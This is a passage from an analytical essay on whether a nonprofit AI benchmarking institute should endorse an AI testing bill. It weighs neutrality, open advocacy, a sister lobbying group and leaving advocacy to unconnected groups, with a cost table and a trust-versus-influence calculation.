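- It can leave advocacy to unconnected groups, taking no position itself but publishing plain summaries and holding briefings that anyone may attend, including the bill's opponents.

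The costs and times below are rough assumptions, and the other entries are judgements based on the cases and experiments described so far.

| Choice | Exposure to attack | Influence on the bill | Extra cost per year | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | Low, though critics can still cite the donor | Modest, through answers to factual questions | $100,000 for part of one person's time | Immediate |
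| Disclose and advocate | High, because critics can quote the endorsement against the benchmark | High with supporters, doubtful with opponents | $600,000 for two senior policy staff and their expenses | Days |
| Create a sister group | Fairly high if it shares a donor, founders or a name | Fairly high once legislators know the group | $1.5 million for four staff, an office and lawyers | Four to six months |
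| Leave it to unconnected groups | Low | Uncertain, because the institute can't choose their demands | $200,000 for summaries and briefings | Immediate if such groups exist, otherwise a year or more |

The $600,000 for open advocacy is also about the most a charity of this size could spend on lobbying under the numerical test in American tax law.

Whether the institute should endorse the bill depends on how much the endorsement would help the bill pass and how much trust it might destroy. Suppose endorsing would raise the chance of passage by 3 percentage points, with a 15% risk that one party stops trusting the benchmark. Because the risk is five times the gain, endorsing makes sense only if the law is worth more than five times as much as that party's trust. If the outcome depends on one undecided committee chair who respects the institute, the endorsement might add 15 points, and the law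 would only have to be worth more than the trust.

In practice, *L* partly depends on *T*. A testing law works only if people believe the tests, and a party that has stopped believing them may repeal the law when it next wins power. This is a reason not to endorse a testing law in particular. Critics could also say, as they did of Gray Swan, that the institute stands to gain from the law. Before saying anything in the bill's favour, the institute should promise to let anyone use the benchmark for free and not to sell the tests that the law requires.

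Under these assumptions, the best choice is probably to leave advocacy to unconnected groups, as long as some are already working on the bill. The sister group costs the most and takes months to set up, and critics can still easily connect it to the institute through their shared donor. The sister group makes more sense if the institute expects to want many laws passed over the next decade and can find the group a different donor.

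### What would change the choice

- How partisan the issue is. If leaders of both parties already support outside testing, an endorsement risks little and open advocacy becomes much more attractive. If only one party does, the endorsement mostly reaches people who would have voted for the bill anyway.
- How soon the vote comes. With three weeks left, a new sister group is useless. With two years, unconnected groups have time to learn the subject, and the institute has time to answer their questions in print.
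- Whether anyone else will make the case. If no other group is working on the bill, legislators may hear only from AI companies. The institute could then publish a narrow technical statement, such as how many of the models it tested last year the bill would have covered.
- What critics already believe. An institute whose founders have campaigned for years gains less from falling silent now, because opponents will quote the old speeches.
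- Whether there will be another chance. The institute can endorse a bill next year if it stays neutral this year, but it can't take an endorsement back. That is a good reason to wait when the other facts are unclear, unless this is likely to be the last such bill for a long time.
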